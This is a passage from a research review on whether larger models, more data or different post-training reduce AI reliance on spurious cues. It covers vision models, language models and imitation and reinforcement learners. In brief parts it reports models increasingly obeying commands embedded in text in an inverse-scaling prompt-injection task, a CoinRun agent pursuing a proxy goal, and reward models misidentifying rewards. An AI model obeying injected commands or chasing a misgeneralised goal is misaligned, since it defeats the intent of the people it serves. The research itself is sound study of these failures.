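| ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion, filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

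This is some of the best evidence for advocates of scaling. With the training images fixed, the largest model's drop in accuracy from the easy group to the hard group was about half the smallest model's. But its errors on the easy group had also halved, so it still misclassified hard photographs nearly twice as often as easy ones. Wang and colleagues also report that larger models had better effective robustness, contrary to what Radford and colleagues found on the older test sets.

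Extra data helped less. Models trained on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs had a slightly smaller drop in accuracy than those trained on LAION's two billion. Careful filtering helped more, and a ViT-L/14 trained on a billion filtered pairs had a smaller drop than the much larger bigG. This filtering doesn't require anyone to know about particular problem cases, such as polar bears on grass, so it is closer to ordinary scaling than the repairs that worked on Waterbirds.

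Models trained only on ImageNet had smaller drops than comparable CLIP models. For the ViT-B/16 design, the drop was 10 points after ImageNet training and 20 after CLIP training on LAION-2B. ImageNet training is not necessarily more robust in general, because the photographs were found by searching for CLIP's mistakes. The CLIP model used in that search had the largest drop, 30.2 points, compared with 24.2 for a model of the same design trained on LAION-2B.

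ImageNet-A has the opposite bias. It contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while the scores of more accurate models rose steeply. Comparing a model below the ResNet-50's accuracy with one above it would therefore show a jump in robustness that came largely from how the photographs were chosen.

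A test built from one model's errors can still be informative about others. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared how much accuracy 89 models lost in each category when the usual misleading cues were weak or absent. Across pairs of models, these losses had an average correlation of 0.69, so different networks tended to be weak on the same categories. This weakens the hope that networks' errors are unrelated and will cancel out.

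Later work has questioned whether CounterAnimal mainly measures reliance on backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drops to other differences between the photographs, such as viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture, and confusion between similar species. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) separated the animals from their backgrounds, but the gaps of about 10 and 6 points for two large CLIP models trained on filtered data hardly changed. These models were among those with the smallest drops, so size and filtering may have reduced their reliance on backgrounds more than the remaining gaps suggest.

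### SpuriVerse

Newer vision-language models combine an image network with a large language model and give text answers to questions about pictures. Nobody can list all the cues in their training data beforehand. *SPELUNKA* (2026) notes that most methods for finding such cues require a defined classification task, which these models lack.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's mistakes instead. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from four existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then asked GPT-4o which of these errors a spurious correlation could explain and what the cue might be. This left 1,717 errors. They had already told GPT-4o in the prompt that a spurious correlation was the likely cause, so its answers needed checking. Human reviewers accepted 194 of the cases.

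For each suspected pattern, the researchers used an image generator to make ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same right answer. In one case, the cue was an umbrella, which suggested rain although the sun was visibly shining. They kept a pattern if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. That left 124 patterns, each with its original photograph and ten generated pictures containing the cue.

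The last check is good in principle because it changes the cue and keeps the answer, but 30 points is only three pictures in ten. If the cues had no effect and each of the three models independently got half the pictures right, about a third of the cues would still pass by chance. So some of the 124 patterns are probably not real.

The researchers tested 15 models on the original photographs, the generated pictures and a random sample of ordinary questions from the same benchmarks:

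| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 38% | 43% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 38% | 42% | 78% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37% | 43% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 34% | 43% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 33% | 51% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 31% | 38% | 78% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 30% | 32% | 73% |
| o3 | 29% | 50% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 37% | 79% |
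| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23% | 34% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 23% | 74% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 21% | 25% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 35% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 47% | 83% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 15% | 32% | 73% |
| *Random guessing* | *41%* | *41%* | *41%* |

Every model did worse than random guessing on the original photographs. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because each photograph was included only after GPT-4o, a strong model, had chosen a tempting wrong answer. The selection most clearly biases the results against GPT-4o, which ties for last on these photographs but comes third on the generated pictures. The generated pictures are not a neutral test either, since three of the models helped to select the patterns. The ordinary questions may also be easier for reasons unrelated to the cue.

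The models could often do better with the same pictures. When the researchers told GPT-4o to describe any misleading features before answering, without naming the cue, its score on the original photographs rose from 16 to 42 per cent and its score on ordinary questions fell by only two points. GPT-4o seems to have had relevant information that it did not use, like the networks that could recognise a bird but relied on the water behind it.

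All 15 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe the systems of late 2026. The test also does not cover cues that almost never fail. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) showed five models altered pictures of familiar subjects, such as a puma with five legs, and asked whether the animal had four. All five models were always right about the unaltered pictures, but they averaged only 25 per cent on the altered ones. Pumas almost always have four legs, so a model gains almost nothing in training by counting them.

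### Training against shortcuts in general

Yang and colleagues also tried to teach two of the models to avoid shortcuts. They fine-tuned both models on some of the patterns and tested them on a separate fifth of the patterns, about 25.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 11B, new patterns | Llama 11B, ordinary questions | Qwen 7B, new patterns | Qwen 7B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
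| Original photographs | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with the cue | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The gains were large and extended to cues absent from the fine-tuning data. This counts against the critics' claim that new evidence must be collected for every cue. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of using the whole scene, and that ordinary accuracy fell because it had depended on shortcuts.

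A model could instead have learned to distrust obvious answers, since they were usually wrong in the generated pictures. That habit would also work on new patterns, but it would reduce accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Mixing in ordinary questions recovered roughly half of the lost accuracy but lost some of the gains. A fairer test of the skill would use pairs of pictures, one where the obvious answer is wrong and one where it is right.

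### Larger models in the same family

Most comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of size, because larger models are usually also trained on different data and with newer methods. Models from the same family are easier to compare, though their developers may still have changed more than size. In SpuriVerse, Llama 90B did better than Llama 11B on ordinary questions but worse on the original photographs. The difference on the photographs was eight pictures, which is too few to show that the larger size hurt performance.

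Studies of other model families disagree. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling real members of a category from pictures that only contained a misleading cue. *Causal-HalBench* (2025), which altered the context around objects, found that some newer vision-language models were much more susceptible to spurious correlations than older models they beat on general benchmarks. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) tested models on software diagrams that contradicted general knowledge. On the easier of its two tests, larger Qwen3 models did better and larger InternVL3.5 models did worse. On the harder one, most of the larger open models scored below the smallest, which had two billion parameters.

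*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 194 CLIP-type models from 16 families and 24 training sets. As the biases in the tests became more complex, the results departed further from the steady gains that the usual scaling laws predict for larger models and more data. The amount of training data still had a moderate correlation with robustness (0.41) when a test had several misleading attributes. Curated data sets beat unfiltered ones of the same size by up to 25 per cent in worst-group accuracy.

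## Language models compared across sizes, reasoning lengths and stages of training

Researchers got mixed results when they compared vision-language models of different sizes. They have also compared language models by size, length of reasoning and post-training.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest that offered prizes for tasks on which language models got worse as they grew. Of 99 submissions, 11 won a third prize and none met the criteria for a higher one. The models tested covered five orders of magnitude in training computation, and some were kept private so that contestants could not choose examples to suit those models. Hired workers checked a sample of each task's answers, because marking right answers as wrong can also produce inverse scaling.

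The organisers suggest four causes. Larger models may follow memorised text instead of the prompt. In the Memo Trap task, for example, the model has to complete the quotation "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", but larger models chose "fonder" more often. Larger models may also imitate mistakes that people make in the training text, or do an easier task that resembles the real one, such as answering a question as if the word "not" were missing. Finally, they may pick up a misleading pattern from correct examples in the prompt.

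A task called Hindsight Neglect depends on such a pattern. The prompt describes several bets and their outcomes, with the correct answer to whether each bet was worth taking. The model then has to judge a new bet. Suppose this bet offered an 80 per cent chance of winning $50 and a 20 per cent chance of losing $10. Its expected value was 0.8 × $50 − 0.2 × $10 = $38, so it was worth taking even if the person lost.

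In the worked examples, every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so "Was the expected value positive?" and "Did the person win?" always had the same answer. The crowd and the electronic board agreed in the same way in the recordings without counterexamples. The two rules give different answers only on the final question. The workers agreed with every answer they checked, but larger models did worse, as though they were judging the bet by its outcome. A model has to be fairly good at learning from examples before a misleading pattern in them can affect it.

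### Trends that reverse

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest model had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, including Hindsight Neglect. It improved throughout on one task and continued to fall on four.

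Wei and colleagues offer a speculative explanation. Small models can do neither the real task nor the easier distractor task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, and large ones can ignore it and do the real task. Suppose a model does the real task on a share T of two-choice questions, does the distractor task on a share D, and guesses on the rest. If the distractor task always leads to the wrong choice, the model's accuracy is

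$$T + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - T - D) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(T - D)$$

Accuracy falls whenever a larger model size increases D more than it increases T. A score of 50 per cent can come from a model that guesses every time, or from one that processes every question correctly but picks the distractor on half of them. A score well below 50 per cent is more informative, because guessing alone would not produce it.

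This roughly matches Gwern's expectation that networks learn superficial rules first and better ones later. But the largest PaLM model was often no better than the smallest, and the best model still scored near chance on questions with an added "not". Adding one worked example to the prompt made the four remaining downward trends flat or U-shaped. The example is a large hint, though, because it shows the model which of the two tasks to do.

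An improving trend can also reverse. In the Prompt Injection task, a model has to repeat or capitalise a sentence that contains a command, without obeying the command. Models improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training computation, then got worse, perhaps because they had become better at following commands.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect, according to a comment on *inverse scaling prize second round winners*. But GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) later tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the tasks. Most of these models were almost perfect on Hindsight Neglect, and all three scored above 98 per cent on a logic task where the larger contest models had scored close to zero. Claude Sonnet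 4 still did worse on Memo Trap when it reasoned first than when it answered immediately.

Several of the downward trends did not last in the newer results, but this does not show that size reversed them, because the newer models also had different post-training and may have seen the contest questions, which the organisers had published.

### Longer reasoning on the same question

Gema and colleagues also built new tasks to look for cases where longer reasoning makes answers worse. They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the first, they requested a particular amount of reasoning in the prompt, using phrases such as "think harder" and a token limit. In the second, they left the length to the model, collected five answers to each question and ranked the answers by the length of their reasoning.

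One task was to predict 500 students' grades, on a scale from 0 to 10, from records of their habits in a public data set. Study hours had a correlation of 0.73 with grades, while several other habits had little or none. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave only slightly too much weight to the less predictive habits. As its reasoning got longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate.

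The nine models did not all respond in the same way. The table shows how longer reasoning affected the accuracy of their grade predictions when the prompt contained no examples:

| Model | Prompt sets the length | Model chooses the length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Worse | Worse |
| o3-mini | Worse | Worse |
| Claude Opus 4 | Worse | No clear trend |
| DeepSeek R1 | Worse | No clear trend |
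| Qwen3 32B | Better | No clear trend |
| Claude Sonnet 4, o3, o4-mini, QwQ 32B | No clear trend | No clear trend |

The prompt contained no other students, so the models must have learned during training to associate sleep and stress with grades. The association is reasonable in general but predicts these students' grades poorly, and longer reasoning gave some models more opportunity to rely on it.

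When the researchers added 8 or 16 students with their grades to the prompt, every model became more accurate. Longer reasoning then made no difference for eight of the nine models. The paper is inconsistent about the ninth, o3-mini, which may still have got worse with longer reasoning. The models' written reasoning suggests that they looked for the most similar students among the examples and used those students' grades as a guide. This works well but doesn't require knowing what affects grades.

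Another version of the task shows the limits of examples. The researchers arranged the data so that students who studied more had higher grades overall (a correlation of 0.63) but lower grades within each of several groups (about −0.96). The typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 grade points when the examples came from the student's own group and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from a different group. Increasing the reasoning from 100 to 20,000 tokens made no difference. Poor reasoning is not the only cause, since examples from the wrong group may not contain enough information for a good prediction. But the result resembles the problem critics see in fine-tuning on recordings from one town, where the model learns a new pattern that may hold only there.

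### Distraction and familiar puzzles

A much easier task produced a similar effect. A prompt might list an apple and an orange, include some irrelevant probabilities, and end with a question about the number of fruits. The correct answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning got longer. In one case, the items were a board game and a video game, with a 13 per cent chance that they were imported. Opus's reasoning included 2 as a possible answer more than once, but Opus then multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26.

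OpenAI's o3 was less affected by irrelevant probabilities, but it did poorly when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle. One prompt gave a 50.7 per cent chance that two people in a room shared a birthday, and the question was how many rooms there were. Adding irrelevant sentences to such prompts made o3 more accurate, probably because the puzzle became harder to recognise. It seems to have learned a shortcut, using familiar wording as a cue to apply a complicated method.

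Neither way of varying the length of reasoning isolates its effect. A model that chooses how long to reason may reason for longer because it has already gone wrong. A prompt that tells it to "ultrathink", one of the researchers' phrases, may suggest that the question is difficult. In a further experiment, the researchers told models that they did not have to use the whole token limit, and longer reasoning then did less harm to the two Claude 4 models' grade predictions.

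Gema and colleagues designed most of these tasks to expose particular failures, so the results do not show how often longer reasoning does harm in ordinary use. Longer reasoning made little difference on standard arithmetic tests, and it mostly helped or had no effect on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks.

### Irrelevant details in mathematics

GSM-IC, a benchmark from 2023, adds irrelevant information to primary-school word problems. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) cites it as evidence that such information can substantially reduce accuracy. By 2025 the benchmark was much easier for leading models. Gema and colleagues selected its hardest distractors, which had the same topic as the problem, similar numbers and overlapping characters. Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini were still highly accurate on these at every reasoning length.

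Newer versions of the test can still mislead small models. In *DAGGER* (2026), which focuses on languages with little training text, distractors reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B from 53.7 to 13 per cent on one set of problems. The most harmful distractors were quantities belonging to people or things related to the subject of the problem. Reasoning models did better, but their accuracy fell by 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points, and they used about five times as many tokens as standard models.

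Some evidence suggests that size helps. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) added irrelevant numbers to worked examples in prompts for Llama 2, an older model family. On complex problems, only the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, clearly got worse as more of the examples contained such numbers. On simple problems, accuracy did not rise steadily with size.

These results come from small or old models, so they do not settle whether irrelevant details still mislead the leading systems of 2026. A high score on GSM-IC would not settle it either, since Claude Sonnet 4 did well on that benchmark but still got worse with longer reasoning on the apple-and-orange questions. Harder distractors would make a better test. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used a language model to write long documents on the same topic as a problem, designed to make the problem harder without changing its answer.

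### Finding accidental correlations in post-training data

Developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, each meant to teach a behaviour such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. *Chunky Post-Training* investigates what else these collections teach. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and then gave 5 + 8 = 13 as the correct answer. It could evidently do the sum, but something in the wording of the question led it to contradict the user. Haiku answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials, but to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" in none of 20.

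The researchers built a search tool called SURF to find such failures. It starts with a description of the failure and a list of prompt features, such as being in Russian. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five of these features. The model under test answers the prompts, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 according to how clearly it shows the failure. SURF keeps the prompts with the highest scores and gives each feature a the weight

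$$w(a) = \sum_j s_j\,\mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

where $s_j$ is the score for prompt j and $A_j$ the set of features used to write it. A feature used in two prompts with scores of 90 and 70 has a weight of 160, so SURF will choose it eight times as often as a feature used once, in a prompt that scored 20. Repeating the process concentrates the search on combinations of features that tend to produce the failure.

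The search found failures in every model tested, including versions of Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Because SURF keeps the worst cases, its results do not measure how common the failures are in ordinary use. When the researchers reworded the prompts, however, the models still failed in tens of per cent of trials for most of the behaviours. Failures became much less frequent when the researchers included the system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

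A second tool, TURF, searches the training data for the source of a model's failure. It finds the 1,000 training responses most similar to the failed response in the relevant respect, then counts the features their prompts share. The researchers used it on Tülu 3, a family of models that the institute Ai2 made by post-training Llama 3.1 and released with all its training data. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal vocabulary. TURF traced this to coding examples with elaborate wording. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85 per cent of them in one coding collection.

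To test whether the shared feature caused the error, the researchers also trained models on altered data. About 250 of the original examples correct false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned from them to deny true claims as well, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of these examples reduced the error, as did adding examples that confirmed true claims. In every case, the models still rejected more than 90 per cent of false claims. The added examples were the kind of counterexamples that ERM needs, and the developers could provide them without enlarging the model.

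### The same fine-tuning data at three sizes

Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three were trained on the same examples in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to reproduce sample answers, and their later training was similar. The researchers tested each version for three accidental habits, each tied to a cue in the prompt: giving short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, writing code without any introduction when the prompt contained "Write a Python function", and using a particular format for maths problems that included a character's backstory. They measured how much more often each habit appeared when the prompt contained its cue.

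All three sizes of model had learned the habits to a significant degree. The 8-billion-parameter model showed them most consistently, but the habits did not clearly decline with size. This is good evidence against the idea that larger models automatically ignore accidental correlations in their post-training data.

But three habits are a small sample, and none of them necessarily makes an answer wrong. The cues predicted the form of the training answers, so learning them lowered the loss, and there is no obvious reason why a larger model would not learn them too. A harder test for the critics' position would compare the three sizes on a habit that conflicts with facts the models have already learned, such as denying true statements about inventions.

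The ranking of the Claude models depended on the habit being tested. Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user in 52 per cent of the prompts SURF selected, Sonnet 4.5 in 39 per cent and Opus 4.5 in 9 per cent. For unnecessary code, the figures were 28, 15 and 32 per cent. Even if Opus is the largest of the three, the models may also differ in their post-training, so neither set of figures isolates the effect of size.

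### Different methods of post-training

The training method can also affect what a model learns from the same misleading data. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two methods that use preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour the better of two answers, while Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses answers marked as good or bad. The researchers applied each method to Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using nine data sets that each had a misleading pattern in 10 per cent of examples in one version and 90 per cent in another.

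In most cases, moving from 10 to 90 per cent had little effect on accuracy. The models may still have learned the patterns. If correct answers in training usually contain an unnecessary date, for example, a model may learn to add dates to answers that are still correct, which an accuracy score would not detect.

The largest drop came from a set of questions about documents. In the misleading examples, the preferred response was always "no answer". The table shows accuracy with 10 per cent and then 90 per cent of such examples:

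| Method | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.2% → 12.2% | 48.2% → 13.3% | 47.2% → 7.0% |
| DPO | 26.7% → 26.9% | 31.3% → 25.0% | 34.8% → 33.3% |
| KTO | 28.2% → 21.9% | 29.7% → 6.9% | 34.1% → 31.2% |

The largest model lost the most accuracy with supervised fine-tuning and the least with KTO. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the sample answers, so a larger model may have learned to say "no answer" more reliably. Shuieh and colleagues say larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive.

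No method was best for every task. With 10 per cent misleading examples, supervised fine-tuning was more accurate than the preference methods on questions about documents. On arithmetic, however, it averaged about 54 per cent, while DPO and KTO averaged nearly 80 per cent. A developer who chooses a method for its accuracy on one type of task could therefore make the model more vulnerable on another.

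### When pretraining and post-training have opposite effects

Studies of model size can disagree when some test pretrained models, where scale may help, and others test finished models, where it may not. Larger models may learn more from pretraining about which facts are true and which features matter, but if post-training then rewards a misleading cue, the finished model may use the cue anyway, as Haiku did with simple sums.

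*Chunky Post-Training* traces one habit of Tülu 3 to its fine-tuning data. The model often ends its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in 93 per cent of the answers to such problems in that data. When the researchers removed the phrase from the data, the resulting models never used it, so the habit did not come from pretraining.

Post-training makes some shortcuts worse but not others. In one Inverse Scaling Prize task, models had to copy a sentence without correcting its mistakes, and performance fell more sharply as models grew in some series fine-tuned to follow instructions. In another task, models had to break a repeating pattern, and among the larger models only GPT-4 and OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-3 series ever succeeded.

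Reinforcement learning had similarly mixed effects on Tülu 3, strengthening some accidental habits and weakening others, but it generally did not remove them. For example, when maths problems contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, Tülu 3 more often wrote code for a mathematics program it could not run, and sometimes invented the results. Adding LaTeX without changing a problem's meaning increased this behaviour by 50 per cent and lowered accuracy. The effect persisted after reinforcement learning on maths problems, even though that training rewarded correct answers.

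The rest of the prompt also affects a model's answers. Tülu 3 denied fewer true inventions when other exchanges came before the question, even when those exchanges were examples of denying false claims. Two studies can therefore get different results for the same finished model if one uses single questions and the other includes a system prompt or an earlier conversation.

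## Systems that act: learning from recordings and learning from interaction

Unlike a model that labels photographs, a system that drives a car or plays a game influences what it sees next. A shortcut that causes very few errors on recordings can therefore spoil every decision that follows.

### Braking because the brake light is on

The simplest way to train such a system is behaviour cloning, in which developers record an expert and train a network by ERM to predict each of the expert's actions from what was visible at the time. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine imagine two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well,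 but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking and not a cause.

Some invented numbers show why ERM does not prevent this. Suppose the camera takes 20 pictures a second and the driver brakes once a minute, for three seconds. The light shows what he was doing one picture earlier, so it gives the wrong answer on only two pictures out of 1,200, the one where he starts to brake and the one where he releases the brake. Copying the light is therefore right 99.83 per cent of the time. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light cannot come on until the car has braked. At 40 pictures a second, the rule makes only two errors in 2,400, so its accuracy rises even though the car still never brakes.

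Those two pictures are counterexamples, and the camera shows whether anyone is in the road, so the network has the information it needs to learn the right rule. More recordings might then be enough. De Haan and colleagues tested this in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the network's input, for instance as a small number in the corner of the screen. Networks with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never caught up. In Pong, the network with the extra number predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but played worse.

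In an earlier driving experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V, a network that could see the car's recent path had a lower error on held-out recordings than one that could not (0.83 against 0.99). But when the two networks drove, the one that could see the path covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions, so choosing the network with the lower held-out error would have meant choosing the worse driver.

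### Choosing a rule by trying it out

To correct the confusion, de Haan and colleagues train a single network while hiding random subsets of its inputs and telling it which ones are hidden. The network learns a separate rule for each subset. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ rules, or more than a billion for the 30 features extracted from each Pong picture. The researchers then search for the best rule by letting the network play whole episodes under different rules and recording the total reward. They use a linear model to estimate how much each input adds to the reward, and concentrate the search on the promising subsets.

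On the two control tasks, this method found the true causes and performed nearly as well as a network trained without the misleading input. It took tens of episodes, while another method that learns by interaction needed about 1,500 on one of the tasks. It was probably so quick because the network had already learned the right rule from the recordings, along with many wrong ones, and the trial runs were needed only to pick out the right one. Retraining the last layer on Waterbirds worked for much the same reason.

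The researchers also tried asking an expert what he would do in selected situations. This helped on the control tasks but not on the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with an expert is an imperfect substitute for the score. The repair also worked less well on one task when they scrambled the inputs so that each one mixed causes with irrelevant features. They tested it only in fairly simple artificial settings, and images of real streets are not already separated into 30 distinct features.

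### Larger models and 8,300 hours of play

Trial runs might be unnecessary if a large enough network, with enough recordings, came to prefer the right rule by itself. The most direct test of this comes from Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. They began with a toy version of the braking problem, in which a small network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from the previous step, and three random numbers. The right rule is to brake for obstacles and ignore the rest, but obstacles last for several steps, so the light is also a good predictor. The researchers scored each network by

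$$c = \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, no light}) - \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{no obstacle, light})$$

A score of zero means the network is equally likely to brake in either case, and a score of 2.3 means it is ten times as likely to brake for the obstacle. A perfect network would have an infinite score.

All the networks with nonlinear layers learned an approximately correct rule, and deeper ones learned it faster. A purely linear network made no progress, although a linear rule would solve the problem. This failure is odd because the loss of such a network has no false minimum where training could get stuck. The network may have needed far more steps or a different learning rate.

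The researchers then trained models on recordings of people playing more than 40 video games. The full collection contains 8,300 hours of play, or about 650 million pairs of a picture and an action. Each model sees the screen and the actions so far, and predicts the next keyboard and mouse action 20 times a second, so it can copy earlier actions much as the car copies its brake light. Yue and colleagues kept the earlier actions as input anyway, because models that had them played more like people.

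For the scaling test they trained models of 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 6, 12, 25, 50 and 100 per cent of a set of about 500 million pictures. Nobody can list the true causes of a good move in so many games, so the researchers measured how much each model relied on the screen. They replaced some pictures in a recording with pictures from other scenes of the same game, left the actions alone, and compared the model's predictions before and after:

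$$\text{score}(f) = \sum_{b}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(o_{b,k}, a_{b,k}),\; f(\tilde{o}_{b,k}, a_{b,k})\big)$$

Here o is the original pictures, õ the altered ones and a the actions, and the sum covers K points in each recording b. KL, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, is zero if altering the pictures leaves the prediction unchanged, as it would for a model that only copied earlier actions.

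The score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except on the smallest data set, which had 30 million pictures. This is good evidence that scale can weaken a shortcut in a system that acts. In the paper, Yue and colleagues claim the effect only for "some types of causal reasoning", though on their project page they call scale a "practical, robust solution".

The score measures only whether a model uses the picture at all, so it can't support the bolder claim. Pictures contain shortcuts too. A model that braked only when a brake light appeared on the screen would still score well, because swapping the pictures would change its predictions. The score also kept rising after models had begun to overfit. At some points in training, the 600-million-parameter model scored higher with 30 million pictures than with 500 million. The score does rise with more data when the researchers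 compare each model at its lowest test loss.

The models' play improved less evenly than the score. Yue and colleagues tested them in two simple games of their own, three times each:

| Parameters | Layers | Seconds per hovercraft lap | Hits made minus hits taken in a shooting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 10 | 42 | 24 |
| 300 million | 20 | 37 | 21 |
| 600 million | 9 | 44 | 28 |
| 1.2 billion | 22 | 37 | 37 |

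The lap times follow the number of layers rather than the number of parameters. That would fit the toy problem, where the improvement came from depth, but four models and three runs are too few to be sure. In commercial games, the researchers judged videos of play without knowing which model had produced each one, and they preferred the play of the largest model.

Two things besides scale also helped. The first was the action decoder, a small second network that receives a single summary of the intended action from the main network and turns it into key presses and mouse movements. The researchers saw pronounced causal confusion when they trained a model without the decoder on little data. The second was human correction. A person watched trained models play and took over when a model got stuck or behaved strangely. These corrections made up less than 1 per cent of the annotated data, but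 they came from situations that the model's own actions had created, which ordinary recordings cover least well. The comparison across sizes did not vary the decoder or the corrections.

A maze in the game Quake shows a different weakness of learning from recordings. The player has to press three red buttons to open a door, and according to the project page, the largest model pressed all three in about 20 per cent of its runs. When given the instruction "press the red button", it succeeded in about 80 per cent, so it was evidently able to press them. But pressing a button changes the recorded actions very little, since many players do it while turning round, so training barely penalises a model that skips the buttons.

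### One reward, two possible aims

In reinforcement learning, a rule that works only on recordings should soon fail, but the reward can still fit more than one goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, one of the games that Gwern cites. The obstacles and enemies changed from level to level, but the coin was always at the far right. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level.

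When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, a clear case of goal misgeneralisation. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that in a repetition with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of the test levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5 per cent, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

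The agent learned to cope with new obstacles by training on a hundred thousand levels, but none of them was a counterexample to going right. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. The incentive to do so must have been small. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it 55 per cent of the time, it misses the reward in only 0.9 per cent of all levels (45 per cent of the 2 per cent). *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that the counterexamples need not cover the whole level. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere.

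These results support variety in the one respect that matters, and a developer has to know which respect that is or find it by luck. They don't show whether a larger network would need fewer counterexamples.

### When the reward is itself a prediction

In CoinRun the reward was at least correct. For many tasks nobody can write down a correct reward, so developers ask people which of two behaviours they prefer and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the answers. The usual formula gives each behaviour a total reward r and sets the probability that people prefer B to A at

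$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Reinforcement learning then trains the system to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied three simulated robot arms. They generated the preferences from a true reward that they had chosen themselves, which let them check the result. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons:

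| Task | Preferences predicted correctly (test data) | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
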